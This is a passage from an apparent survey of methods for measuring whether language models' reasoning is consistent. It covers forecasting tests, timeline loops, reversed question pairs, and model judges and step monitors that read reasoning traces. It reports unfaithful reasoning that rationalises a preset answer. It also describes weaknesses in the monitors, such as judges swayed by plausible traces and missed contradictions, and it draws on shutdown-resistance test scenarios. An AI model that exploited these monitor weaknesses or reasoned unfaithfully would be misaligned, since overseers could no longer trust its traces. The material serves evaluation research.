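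Passing the test proves even less, because wildly inaccurate probabilities can pass. A model that gives a probability of 0.9 to snow in the Sahara tomorrow, and 0.1 to no snow, is safe from this pair of bets. More generally, if a model's probabilities satisfy all the axioms, no set of bets at those prices can guarantee a loss.

### Forecasts that break the rules

Paleka and colleagues turn the betting argument into a score. The score is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee in an imagined market that opens at the model's prices and adjusts each price as the bettor trades. If the prices open at 0.6 and 0.5, the bettor trades until they reach about 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1. The guaranteed profit is about 0.01, much less than the 0.1 above, because the prices move against the bettor.

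This score penalises errors more heavily in probabilities near 0 or 1. The probabilities 0.6 and 0.5 miss a total of 1 by 0.1, as do 0.89 and 0.01, but the first pair scores just over 0.01 and the second about 0.057. A set of answers fails if it scores 0.01 or more, so the first pair only just fails. By design, the score gives little weight to small differences between runs, because few people would reject an election model for giving a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next.

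The researchers tested eight models from 2024 on questions from two forecasting sites and questions generated from news articles. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58% of the negation tests and 56% of the paraphrase tests on the forecasting-site questions. On the news questions, it failed 52% and 53%, respectively.

Models that broke the rules less also tended to forecast better. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Violations of the conditional rule correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions forecasters that broke the rule more were, if anything,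 slightly more accurate. The sample of forecasters was small, and Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that the link arises partly because stronger models are better at both following the rules and forecasting.

They also point out that a forecaster can pass the negation and paraphrase tests by answering 0.5 to everything. The same answers fail the conditional test, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. This may help explain why the conditional test tracks accuracy better.

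If consistent models forecast better, making a model more consistent might improve its forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini by replacing its answers with the prices at which the imaginary bettor stops trading. The model became more consistent on the rules used for the correction, but neither its consistency on other rules nor its accuracy reliably improved. The corrected answers can also still violate the rule being enforced. If a model gives a question 0.5, a paraphrase 0.6 and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 0.7, correcting neighbouring pairs produces about 0.55 and 0.65 for the first two, which still differ.

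A more recent result in medicine suggests the opposite. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) had ten frontier models produce an output for a concept and then grade their own work. The models that agreed with themselves more were also more vulnerable to mistakes from a physician-validated clinical dataset. Ten models is a small sample for a correlation, but evaluators can't assume that a more consistent model is safer.

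### Loops in a timeline

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested transitivity on a larger scale in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*. They asked 12 models about the order of every pair in sets of 20 items, such as artworks or historical figures. Asking about each pair in both directions made 380 questions per set. Other sets covered the positions of American cities and states.

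Each answer about which of two items came first becomes an arrow from the earlier item to the later one. If the answers fit a single timeline, the items can be arranged in a row with every arrow pointing forward. If the model puts A before B, B before C and C before A, the arrows form a loop and no such arrangement exists. Lin and colleagues estimate the smallest number of arrows they would have to reverse to remove all the loops. Finding the exact minimum is too slow in general, so they sort the items by how many arrows point at each and count the arrows that run backwards, which may give a number above the true minimum.

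The score is the number of backward arrows divided by 190, the number of pairs, although each pair can produce two arrows. GPT-4o's score of 4.21% on artworks therefore means 8 backward arrows out of as many as 380. DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.68% on artworks and 9.50% on ancient figures. Smaller models did much worse. Llama-3-8B scored between 24% and 27% on the three timelines, and DeepSeek-V2-16B scored between 56% and 84%. Several models never contradicted themselves about the east–west order of cities, but none was consistent on every task.

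Lin and colleagues propose two repairs. The graph-based repair puts the items in an order and reverses every arrow that disagrees with it. The energy-based repair starts from a consistent arrangement, giving each item *i* a position *x*ᵢ on a line, and then moves the items to fit the model's answers as well as possible. An answer that *i* comes before *j* adds a penalty of

`max(0, 1 + xᵢ − xⱼ)`

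which is zero only if *i* sits at least one unit before *j*. For the loop of A, B and C, the positions cancel when the three penalties are added, so the total can't fall below 3. Putting the items in the order A, B, C gives exactly 3, but so does B, C, A. The repair has to break one of the three answers, and nothing in the answers indicates which one is false.

With more answers, both repairs work roughly like a majority vote. In a test on American states, Lin and colleagues started from the true order and reversed some of the arrows at random. The energy-based repair almost recovered that order when few arrows were reversed. A model's real mistakes may not be random, though, and if most of its answers agree on a falsehood, the repair will change the rest to match. The inconsistency scores from the two methods had a correlation of 0.982 across models and tasks. This suggests that the methods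 measure the same thing, but not that the repaired answers are true.

For a family-tree test, Lin and colleagues gave the models ten facts about 11 people, such as "A is the father of B", and asked for the remaining relations. GPT-o4-mini scored 1.96%, DeepSeek-R1 9.80% and DeepSeek-V2-16B 84.31%. The formula here counts wrong answers rather than contradictions between answers, because the facts in the prompt determine every answer. The same is true of a test on an invented map whose layout was in the prompt. A model that swapped east and west throughout this map would get every east–west question wrong without any two of its answers conflicting. Some of the family-tree errors do conflict. For example, DeepSeek-R1 made the same person one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother.

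### The same question in reverse

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?". They removed ambiguous pairs and those where the same answer to both questions could be right, such as when X and Y might be equal. They put each question in the remaining 4,834 pairs to each of 15 models ten times.

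One pair of questions concerns the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it reasoned that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again answered no. In 200 runs of each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. A reader who saw only one of these traces might accept it. The fault appears only when the two are compared, because the model uses hemispheres to decide the first question but not the second. In other pairs, models gave different release dates for the same film.

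Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair of questions only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model's answers to similar questions also had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points, and this lean had to favour the wrong answer on the question it got wrong more often. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, with 13.49% of pairs flagged. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget had only two flagged pairs, or 0.04%. These rates leave out contradictions that occur without a lean towards yes or no, so they don't measure how often the models contradict themselves in general.

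The researchers interpret the flagged pairs as unfaithful reasoning, in which the model first leans towards yes or no and the trace then justifies that answer. They concede that different wordings might instead lead the model to recall different facts, but the two answers conflict under either explanation.

A model can also avoid contradictions by not answering. When Arcuschin and colleagues raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking budget from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the rate of flagged pairs rose slightly. The model had declined some questions for lack of information when it had the smaller budget, but with the larger one it sometimes invented reasons for a yes or a no.

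### Repeated runs, and what replaced a human ranking

Models generate text partly at random, so two answers can conflict by chance. Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, distinguish the effect of reversing a prompt from this random variation and from the effect of paraphrase. An evaluator can measure the random variation by asking the same question many times.

The best-known measure of this kind began as a survey. In *The Hot Mess Theory of AI Misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned the common assumption that a highly intelligent AI would pursue one goal consistently. He had volunteers list 60 entities, including animals, well-known people, organisations and machine learning models. Five people then ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He asked about coherence in three ways: how well a single fixed goal explains the entity's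 behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

Within each category, the more intelligent one group ranked an entity, the less coherent the other group tended to rank it. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein concluded that they may have interpreted the question differently. He also noted that people might see an intelligent creature as incoherent only because they don't understand its plans. He called for objective measures, such as how stable a machine learning model's performance is under small changes to the task or the random seed.

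Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, supply such a measure, with Sohl-Dickstein among the authors. They run each question at least 30 times and split the model's error into two parts. Bias is the gap between its average answer and the correct one, and variance is the spread of its answers around their average:

`error = bias² + variance`

`error-incoherence = variance / error`

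Several versions of this split give similar results. The easiest to work through uses squared gaps. Take a question with one right and one wrong option, and let *e* be the share of runs in which the model chooses the wrong one. Adding up the squared gaps for both options gives an error of 2*e*, of which 2*e*² is bias and 2*e*(1 − *e*) is variance. Dividing the variance by the error gives an error-incoherence of 1 − *e*, which is the model's accuracy.

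| Correct answers in 30 runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 27 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

The measure describes what a model's errors are like, not how many it makes, so a model that is wrong every time gets the score for perfect coherence, while one that is right 27 times out of 30 scores close to the maximum for incoherence. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique posted online, objects that a rock and a broken model that always gives the same output are both extremely coherent by this definition.

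Over many questions, the score no longer equals accuracy, because it also depends on how the errors are distributed. Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Their clearest finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of the reasoning. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, but difficulty alone does not seem to explain the rise, because longer runs of the same question also had more variable errors than shorter ones, at similar accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models had less error-incoherence on easy questions and more on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues describe the latter trend as noisy.

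Variance is also easy to reduce by averaging the answers from several runs. This made it fall in proportion to the number of runs but had no effect on bias.

The new measure improves on the ranking because anyone with access to the model can repeat it, it doesn't depend on how raters understand a word, and it separates steady errors from erratic ones. But the raters had to judge whether an entity's various actions serve a common purpose or undermine each other, and the measure leaves out most of this. The variance calculation compares attempts at the same task, so a model could undo on one task what it achieved on another and still score zero. The measure also needs a correct answer, which the ranking didn't, so for open-ended safety questions Hägele and colleagues could measure only how much the answers varied. They did this by converting each answer to a list of numbers that represents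 its meaning.

In a reply to the critique, someone who appears to be one of the paper's authors accepts that the word "coherence" caused confusion and proposes "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The paper's original abstract used "incoherence", and the revised version uses "error-incoherence". The reply also raises the question of whether errors within a single transcript are related, which the study didn't measure.

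### Faults that don't show in the answers

In the clinic trace, the model writes that cost per patient should determine the choice, then recommends the more expensive clinic. Suppose it recommends clinic B in all 30 runs, and still does when the evaluator reverses or rephrases the question. The answers then agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the contradiction. Nor would it reveal that the figure of $250 per patient is wrong if the model made the same mistake every time.

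Runs can give different answers even when every trace is coherent. With the corrected figures, clinic B is better value if one remote patient counts for more than 1.5 others. The donor's question doesn't specify this weight, so one run might use 2 and recommend B while another uses 1.2 and recommends A, and both traces could be coherent.

Carefully chosen questions can at least test whether the model gives remoteness a stable weight. If the model prefers B at $300 per patient to A at $200, it values a remote patient at least 1.5 times as much as another patient. The evaluator could then ask about a third clinic, just as remote as B, that costs $260 per patient. If the model now prefers A, it values a remote patient at most 1.3 times as much, and no single weight fits both answers. But a model would also pass this test if it gave remoteness a weight of 2 in every answer while writing in every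 trace that cost should decide. The evaluator would have to read the traces alongside the answers to notice that mismatch.

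## Using trained models to judge steps and whole traces

Some faults show only when someone reads the trace alongside the answer. Safety evaluations produce far more traces than people can read, so evaluators often use another trained model to read them. The simplest of these models compare two sentences at a time and return a number, while the most elaborate read the question, trace and answer together and return a written verdict.

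### Comparing sentences two at a time

Two common scores for a pair of sentences are similarity and entailment. To compute similarity, a model turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. To compute entailment, a natural language inference model takes the two sentences in order and returns three probabilities: that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

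ROSCOE and ReCEval, two metrics from 2023, combine several scores of this sort. ROSCOE has separate scores for logical inference, similarity of meaning, and other properties. ReCEval measures whether each step follows from what came before and whether it adds anything new.

Xu, Diao and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?*, use entailment to compare five traces that a model wrote for the same question. For two traces K and L, with sentences *a* and *b*, the score is

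`score(K, L) = min over j of [ max over i of ( ent(aᵢ, bⱼ) − con(aᵢ, bⱼ) ) ]`

where `ent` and `con` are the probabilities of entailment and contradiction. For each sentence in L, the formula finds the sentence in K that supports it best. The worst-supported sentence in L then sets the score, which lies between −1 and 1. Xu and colleagues average this over all pairs of traces, then average the result with a measure of how far the five answers agree.

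One example asks for the nationality of the actor who played a Russian hostage taker in *Hostage for a Day*. GPT-4 answered "American" four times and "Canadian", the correct answer, once. Four votes out of five convert to 0.6 on the scale from −1 to 1. The combined score fell below zero, so the trace scores must have averaged less than −0.6. The traces gave conflicting accounts of who the actor was, which a count of the answers can't show. Over 45 combinations of dataset and model, adding the traces raised the F1 score for detecting wrong answers by an average of 5.1 points.

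The same kind of score has a serious flaw when it is used to judge the steps within one trace rather than to compare traces. Suppose a trace consists of "The museum closes at five", written four times. Each sentence repeats and therefore implies its neighbours, so both similarity and entailment are at or near their maximum. In the useful version of the trace, the model concludes that the visitor has half an hour at most. This follows from the closing time, the present time and the journey taken together, but no single sentence implies it, so a pairwise entailment score is close to zero and the repetitive trace scores higher.

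An evaluator can partly solve this by joining all the earlier steps into one long premise. Several steps can then jointly support a later one, but a step that copies an earlier one still gets full marks. Designers therefore add a separate test for repetition. ReCEval checks for new information, and MarODE, a metric from *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty, 2026), penalizes redundant pairs of steps. Similarity measures also handle negation poorly, since "fund clinic A" and "don't fund clinic A" share a topic and nearly all their words.

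Nandi and colleagues also compared the metrics with human judgements of traces, using a correlation called Somers' D. Roughly, it is the share of pairs that the metric puts in the same order as people do, minus the share it puts in the opposite order, counting only pairs of traces that people scored differently. A metric that always matches people's order gets 1, and one that orders pairs at random gets about 0.

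| Dataset | ROSCOE (average of its scores) | ReCEval | MarODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| ProofWriter | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.34 |
| GSM8K | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| StrategyQA | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

The older metrics do little better than guessing on most of these datasets. Nandi and colleagues designed the metric that does best overall, so it might do less well in an independent comparison. Even at its highest figure, 0.34, it puts about a third of the pairs in the wrong order, if there are no ties.

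### Process reward models

A process reward model reads the question and the steps so far and gives each step a score that estimates how likely it is to be right. Developers train it on solutions whose steps have been labeled, either by people or by a program that continues the solution many times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the correct answer. The name comes from the model's use in training other models, where its scores reward good steps as well as good answers.

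Unlike a pairwise score, this kind of model's score can take into account everything that came before a step. An evaluator picks a threshold and flags any step that scores below it. But the evaluator can't tell from a score of 0.2 whether the step contains an arithmetic slip, ignores a condition in the question or contradicts an earlier line.

The number also measures correctness more than coherence. A step that follows from a false premise fits its trace well, but a model trained to predict correct steps may well give it a lower score. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *AutoRubric* that these models can also be unreliable on subjects or model outputs unlike those in their training data.

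Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, tested the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on finding the first faulty step in a trace. It found the right step 68.83% of the time, compared with 84.88% for the best general language model they prompted. It was at a disadvantage because it specialises in mathematics. Most of the sources of traces were also deliberate attacks on a model's reasoning, which produce faults that rarely occur in ordinary solutions.

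### From a prompt to a verdict

An evaluator can use a general language model as a judge without training it further, by giving it instructions and the transcript and asking for a verdict. Santano's scanner, which checks for the six kinds of inconsistency described earlier, shows what the instructions have to contain.

The judge sees the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the question, the trace and the answer. The judge's prompt lists the kinds of inconsistency and the order in which to test for them. It contrasts kinds that are easy to confuse, such as absent and perfunctory reasoning, and instructs the judge to distinguish an idea the model was exploring from one it had settled on. It also instructs the judge not to check facts or speculate about what happened inside the model.

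The judge must then fill in a form with these fields:

- a label: consistent, inconsistent or not applicable
- the kind of inconsistency
- its confidence: high, medium or low
- a one-sentence summary of the reasoning and another of the answer
- a description of any disconnect between them
- a brief justification

A program can use the first three fields to count results over hundreds of transcripts, and a person can use the others to check a verdict without repeating the whole assessment. For example, to justify its verdict that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reversed itself about the build-system code, the judge quoted the last paragraph of the visible reasoning, so a reader can see that the verdict rests on a summary.

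Filling in the form proved too hard for one of the three judges that Santano tried. DeepSeek V4 Flash often returned output that didn't fit the required structure. Claude Haiku 4.5 managed the structure but missed many of the subtler faults. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and Santano used it for all the main results. With the same prompt and the same 60 test transcripts, they scored as follows:

| Judge | Recall | Precision | F1 |
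|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.55 |

Each score therefore applies only to a particular combination of prompt and judge, and an evaluator who switches to another model has to test the new combination. The figures for Opus 4.6 are also probably a little too high. Santano revised the scanner many times to try to improve Haiku's results, then chose Opus because it did best on the same transcripts used for its published scores. Testing on new transcripts would be fairer.

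### Sixty transcripts, five contradictions

The test transcripts come from InstrumentalEval, a set of scenarios that test whether a model will deceive people, seek power or resist shutdown. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote all the transcripts. Santano left 15 consistent transcripts unchanged and created the inconsistent ones by rewriting either the trace or the answer.

| Category | Transcripts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
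|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 15 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Reversal | 7 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Abandonment | 7 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Perfunctory | 5 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Contradictory | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confused | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Absent | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Not applicable | 8 | 0.875 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Edge cases | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Several recalls don't fit the number of transcripts beside them. A recall of 0.75 is impossible with seven reversals, since five out of seven is 0.71 and six is 0.86. A recall of 0.83 is also impossible with five transcripts, as is 0.80 with four. The recalls for reversal, abandonment, perfunctory and absent reasoning would all be possible if each category had one more transcript. The five edge cases may account for this if they also count under the categories they nearly belong to, but the paper doesn't explain the mismatch.

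Although the judge scored zero for contradictory reasoning, it probably did flag most of the contradictory traces, but as other faults, such as reversals or confused reasoning. It recognised all 15 consistent transcripts, and 94% of the transcripts it called consistent were consistent, so it mistook only about one faulty transcript for a consistent one.

This would matter little to a safety team that wants a list of suspicious transcripts to read, but it would make an estimate of how often a model contradicts itself useless. Santano suggests that coherence and contradiction are matters of degree, with fuzzy boundaries, or that the constructed examples were too subtle.

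The samples are too small to show much more. A judge that correctly identifies 40% of contradictions would still miss five in a row about 8% of the time. The perfect score on consistent transcripts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a judge that wrongly flags one sound transcript in ten would still pass all 15 about 21% of the time.

Constructed faults also differ from natural ones, so a judge could do well on them and still struggle with natural faults. In the warehouse example, the robot's rewritten answer begins "I must shut down now", an obvious contradiction of its trace. Real reversals can be much less obvious, especially when a trace changes direction more than once. In the perfunctory example about a conference on sustainable agriculture, the original transcript had no reasoning, so Santano wrote the single sentence that the judge was supposed to find inadequate.

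### What the scanner flagged in real transcripts

Santano then ran the scanner on unaltered transcripts from DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and gpt-oss-120b. The share flagged as inconsistent ranged from 0% to 26%, but the 0% means very little because it comes from a test with only one transcript per model.

On MORU, a set of 100 open-ended questions about moral uncertainty, the scanner flagged about 1% of the transcripts from DeepSeek and Gemini and 10% of those from gpt-oss-120b. Rates were mostly higher on the multiple-choice questions of SAD, a dataset that tests what models know about themselves and their situation. On questions about which stage of development a text came from, the scanner flagged 26% of Gemini's transcripts, 15% of DeepSeek's and 7% of gpt-oss-120b's. On questions about a model's influence, DeepSeek had the highest rate, at 17%.

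Santano hypothesizes that a model treats its reasoning as a formality when it only has to answer with the letter of a multiple-choice option. Most of the flagged faults were perfunctory or absent reasoning, as this hypothesis predicts. In *AutoRubric*, Jia and colleagues similarly found the most mismatches between reasoning and answer on a mathematics benchmark made up mostly of multiple-choice questions, and thought the format was part of the reason.

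Other explanations are possible, because the two kinds of question differ in subject as well as format, and some of the SAD questions need hardly any thought. For example, one is whether the model can carry over a chess strategy from one conversation to another without reasoning it through again, and a short trace is a reasonable response to that. gpt-oss-120b also shows the opposite pattern, with its highest rate on the open-ended questions and between 2% and 7% on SAD. A direct test of the hypothesis would give the same models the same questions with and without the answer options.

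The text the judge received may also explain part of the result, since Gemini's traces were summaries and at least one of DeepSeek's was empty. Santano used the same judge throughout to put all the rates on one scale, but a judge can still rate a summary more harshly than a full trace. This judge had also passed its test only on open-ended scenarios, so its accuracy on multiple-choice transcripts is unknown.

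Santano advises treating findings about the weaker categories as lower bounds, because the judge misses some faults. The findings are lower bounds only if false alarms are rare. If the judge mistakes brevity for a fault, the true rates on SAD could be lower than the published ones. An evaluator can correct a rate for a judge's known errors, but only with human labels on transcripts of the same kind.

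### Stopping a trace at its first bad step

Wang and colleagues built a monitor that reads another model's output as it is written, whereas Santano's scanner waits until the transcript is complete. The monitor treats the text between blank lines as a step and sends each step to a judge as soon as it is finished, along with the question and all the earlier steps. The judge returns whether the step is safe, the type of any error, a confidence score from 0 to 1, the exact words at fault and a short explanation. If the confidence score is above a threshold the operator sets, the monitor stops the model.

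The prompt reproduces a list of nine errors in three groups:

- **Reading the question:** misinterpreting it, leaving out a condition, or translating it into the wrong symbols.
- **Reasoning:** a logical fallacy, a calculation error, or an inconsistency between steps.
- **Managing the process:** going round in a loop, drifting from the goal, or jumping to a conclusion.

Wang and colleagues, like Santano, tell the judge not to count exploratory statements such as "Maybe X is true" as errors. They also tell it to assess only the newest step, because otherwise it would report the same mistake each time it ran.

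Human annotators labelled 4,111 traces to measure how common the nine errors are. In 1,000 of these, models worked on competition mathematics without interference. The rest came from four attacks, such as planting a wrong answer in the prompt or making the model repeat itself until it runs out of room. In ordinary mathematics, logical fallacies (34.6%) and calculation errors (25.2%) were the most common, while loops and other process failures were rare. Inconsistency made up at most about 5%, compared with 17.3% in an attack that inserts corrupted worked examples into the prompt.

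The monitor's test used faulty traces from all five sources. Wang and colleagues give the total as 450 but say they drew 50 from each source, which makes 250. A score of 84.88% is possible with 450 traces but not with 250, so 450 is probably right.

| Checker | Found the first faulty step | Named the right type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 84.88% | 85.37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.00% | 80.44% |
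| gpt-oss-20b | 82.66% | 75.33% |
| GPT-4o | 73.11% | 70.00% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (process reward model) | 68.83% | – |

By Wang and colleagues' definition, the last column covers only traces in which the judge found the right step. On that basis, the best judge got both the step and the type right in about 72% of traces.

The test is a weaker measure of false alarms. A judge loses the point if it objects too early in a faulty trace, but the score covers only traces that contain an error. Wang and colleagues leave the monitor's behaviour on sound reasoning to future work. This gap matters a great deal for a system that interrupts a model. If the judge wrongly flags one sound step in a hundred, and its mistakes are independent, it will stop about a third of sound 40-step traces.

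### Matching the reasoning to the answer

Jia and colleagues give their judge a narrower task. Their models solve problems that combine text and images, and put the final answer in a box. Without being given the correct answer, the judge works out which answer the reasoning implies and checks whether it matches the boxed one. Under what they call strict accuracy, an answer gets credit only if it is correct and matches the reasoning.

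One of their examples shows what this is meant to catch. A folding door 8 units wide is made of rhombuses, each 0.4 units wide, and the question is how many there are. The model correctly divides 8 by 0.4 to get 20, then halves this for no good reason and adds 1 to get 11. It finally returns to the correct answer, 20, "upon revising the structure", so anyone who marks only the answer would give it full credit.

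Such mismatches are fairly common. The model Vision-G1 answered 53.92% of the problems correctly on average, but its strict accuracy was 48.37%, so about one in ten of its correct answers didn't match the reasoning. Mismatches also became more frequent during training when Jia and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers.

Their remedy is to use a judge during training. For each problem, they collect eight attempts and keep the ones with the right answer. If there are more than three, a language model lists the steps that these attempts share, usually three or four. A judge then checks how many of the listed steps appear in each new attempt, and the model earns a reward for these as well as for the answer. The gap between ordinary and strict accuracy was 2.0 points with this reward, 3.7 points when a judge scored the reasoning without a list, and 6.7 points with no judge. One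 weakness of the method is that a bad habit shared by all the successful attempts would end up on the list.

The judges in these three studies can't be ranked against each other because their tasks differ too much. Comparing an implied number with a boxed one involves two short items and usually has a definite result. Finding the first mistake in a mathematical solution also has a definite result, but the judge has to follow the mathematics, though some attacks leave faults that are easy to see, such as a trace stuck in a loop. Santano's judge has to decide whether a piece of advice reflects an open-ended deliberation, with no correct answer to check against, and then choose among six overlapping labels. The scores also measure different things, since Wang and colleagues count only faulty traces, while Santano includes sound ones too.

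In the clinic trace, a judge with Santano's prompt would probably flag that "cost per patient should decide" conflicts with "fund B", though it might label this either a contradiction or a reversal. It would probably not flag the wrong figure of $250, but Wang and colleagues' monitor should stop at that figure and label it a calculation error.

### Asking the same judge twice

A language model may give a different verdict when it judges the same trace again, unlike a solver with fixed formulas. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) measured how much a judge's verdicts vary. They altered the internal activity of small language models to push them towards wrong answers, then had GPT-5-mini judge whether each resulting trace contained a false premise and whether its conclusion followed from the premises as stated.

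Some cases are easy, such as one where the model writes that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stall and then rejects the statement that they are. Others are debatable. When asked whether "telling on people" is appropriate, a model describes it as whistleblowing and approves. The judge called this a false premise, on the grounds that telling on people usually means reporting minor matters, but not everyone would agree.

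Cox and colleagues ran the judge a second time on 200 traces. Its answer about false premises stayed the same in 92% of them, its answer about whether the conclusion followed in 89.5%, and both answers in 81.5%. These figures are less impressive than they seem, because the judge said "doesn't follow" about three-quarters of the time, and two sets of random verdicts with those proportions would agree on about 64% of traces.

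The judge reversed only 6 of its 148 initial verdicts that a conclusion did not follow, but 15 of its 52 initial verdicts (29%) that one did. On these traces, a single verdict that a conclusion followed was much less dependable than a verdict that it didn't.

An evaluator can reduce this variation by running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict, but mistakes the judge makes consistently will remain, so agreement between runs doesn't show that the judge is right. In Cox and colleagues' data, every trace ended in a wrong answer, so each must have either a false premise or a conclusion that doesn't follow. The judge found neither fault in 5 of the 200 traces in the first run, and it passed 2 of those 5 again in the second.

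### Judges that a trace persuades

A judge needs to see the trace to assess it, but the trace may also win the judge over. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had models judge whether answers were correct, first from the answer alone and then with the reasoning as well. These are some of their results on a set of factual questions:

| Answers from | Judge | Answers that were correct | Passed without the trace | Passed with the trace |
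|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | 35.6% | 63.8% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 46.4% | 52.8% | 91.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.4% | 48.8% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23.2% | 43.0% | 18.8% |

The small judge in the first row passed nearly everything once it had seen the reasoning. Stronger judges were swayed by traces from DeepSeek-V3.1 but not by those from a weak model. Tu and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek traces were plausible even when they were wrong. In the last row, seeing the trace made Claude Sonnet 4.5 stricter and raised its accuracy from 75.8% to 84.0%, but it also rejected more of the correct answers, nearly half of them.

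A judge that passes every answer can score well if most of the answers are right. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 94% of Qwen3-8B's answers were correct. When the same model acted as judge, seeing the trace raised its accuracy from 75.2% to 94.6%, because it then passed 99% of the answers. Tu and colleagues also put together a set of harder problems with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On this set, seeing the trace lowered the judge's accuracy from 67.9% to 57.9%.

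To find out what influenced the judges, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the traces, such as the fact that the Earth takes 365 days to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o passed 48.6% of the answers with the original traces, 39.2% with the statements at the end, and 18.4% with the same statements at the beginning. When all four statements at the beginning contained errors, it passed 23.4%, slightly more than when they were true. Its verdict therefore depended more on where the statements appeared than on whether they were accurate. The insertions lengthened the traces but lowered the pass rate, so length alone can't explain the traces' effect on judges.

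These judges had to decide whether an answer was correct, which is a different task from judging coherence. In one trace, Qwen3-8B tries to identify the girl in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". It first places the song on the wrong album, then gives a consistent account that ends with the wrong name. A judge of coherence would be right to pass this trace, even though a judge of correctness should reject the answer.

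A judge assessing coherence could miss a missing link in the argument because the writing is smooth, and the study doesn't measure that. Tu and colleagues also told their judges to reply with only a verdict, whereas Santano's judge has to summarise the reasoning and the answer and describe any gap between them. This requirement may make a judge harder to sway. An evaluator could test this by taking traces with a known gap, rewriting each in smoother and rougher prose without closing the gap, and checking whether the verdicts change.

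## Formal measures of how well claims fit together

Two model judges can follow written instructions and still weigh the same fault differently. A formula would give the same score whenever the inputs are the same. Philosophers have proposed several formulas for coherence, mostly in work on what justifies a set of beliefs. An evaluator could try these formulas on the claims in a trace.

### Why philosophers wanted more than consistency

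Statements can be consistent but unrelated, like statements about the museum's closing time and the train's colour. A set of unrelated beliefs isn't coherent, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* adds that it isn't incoherent either, because none of its beliefs conflict. A set of beliefs can therefore be coherent, incoherent or neither.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes several attempts to say what is missing. In 1934 A. C. Ewing required each belief in a coherent set to follow logically from the others, a standard that hardly any real set of beliefs meets. Suppose John was at the scene of a robbery, owns the type of gun the robber used, and deposited a large sum in his bank account the next day. These claims fit together, but none follows from the other two. In 1946 C. I. Lewis required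 only that the rest of the set make each member more probable, and the claims about John pass that test.

Laurence BonJour thought that coherence had several aspects, and in 1985 he gave five conditions:

1. The beliefs must be logically consistent.
2. They should also be probabilistically consistent. Someone who believes a claim shouldn't also believe that it is very improbable.
3. Inferential connections between beliefs add to coherence, and more so if they are numerous and strong.
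4. Coherence falls if the beliefs split into groups with few connections between them.
5. Coherence falls if there are anomalies that the beliefs leave unexplained.

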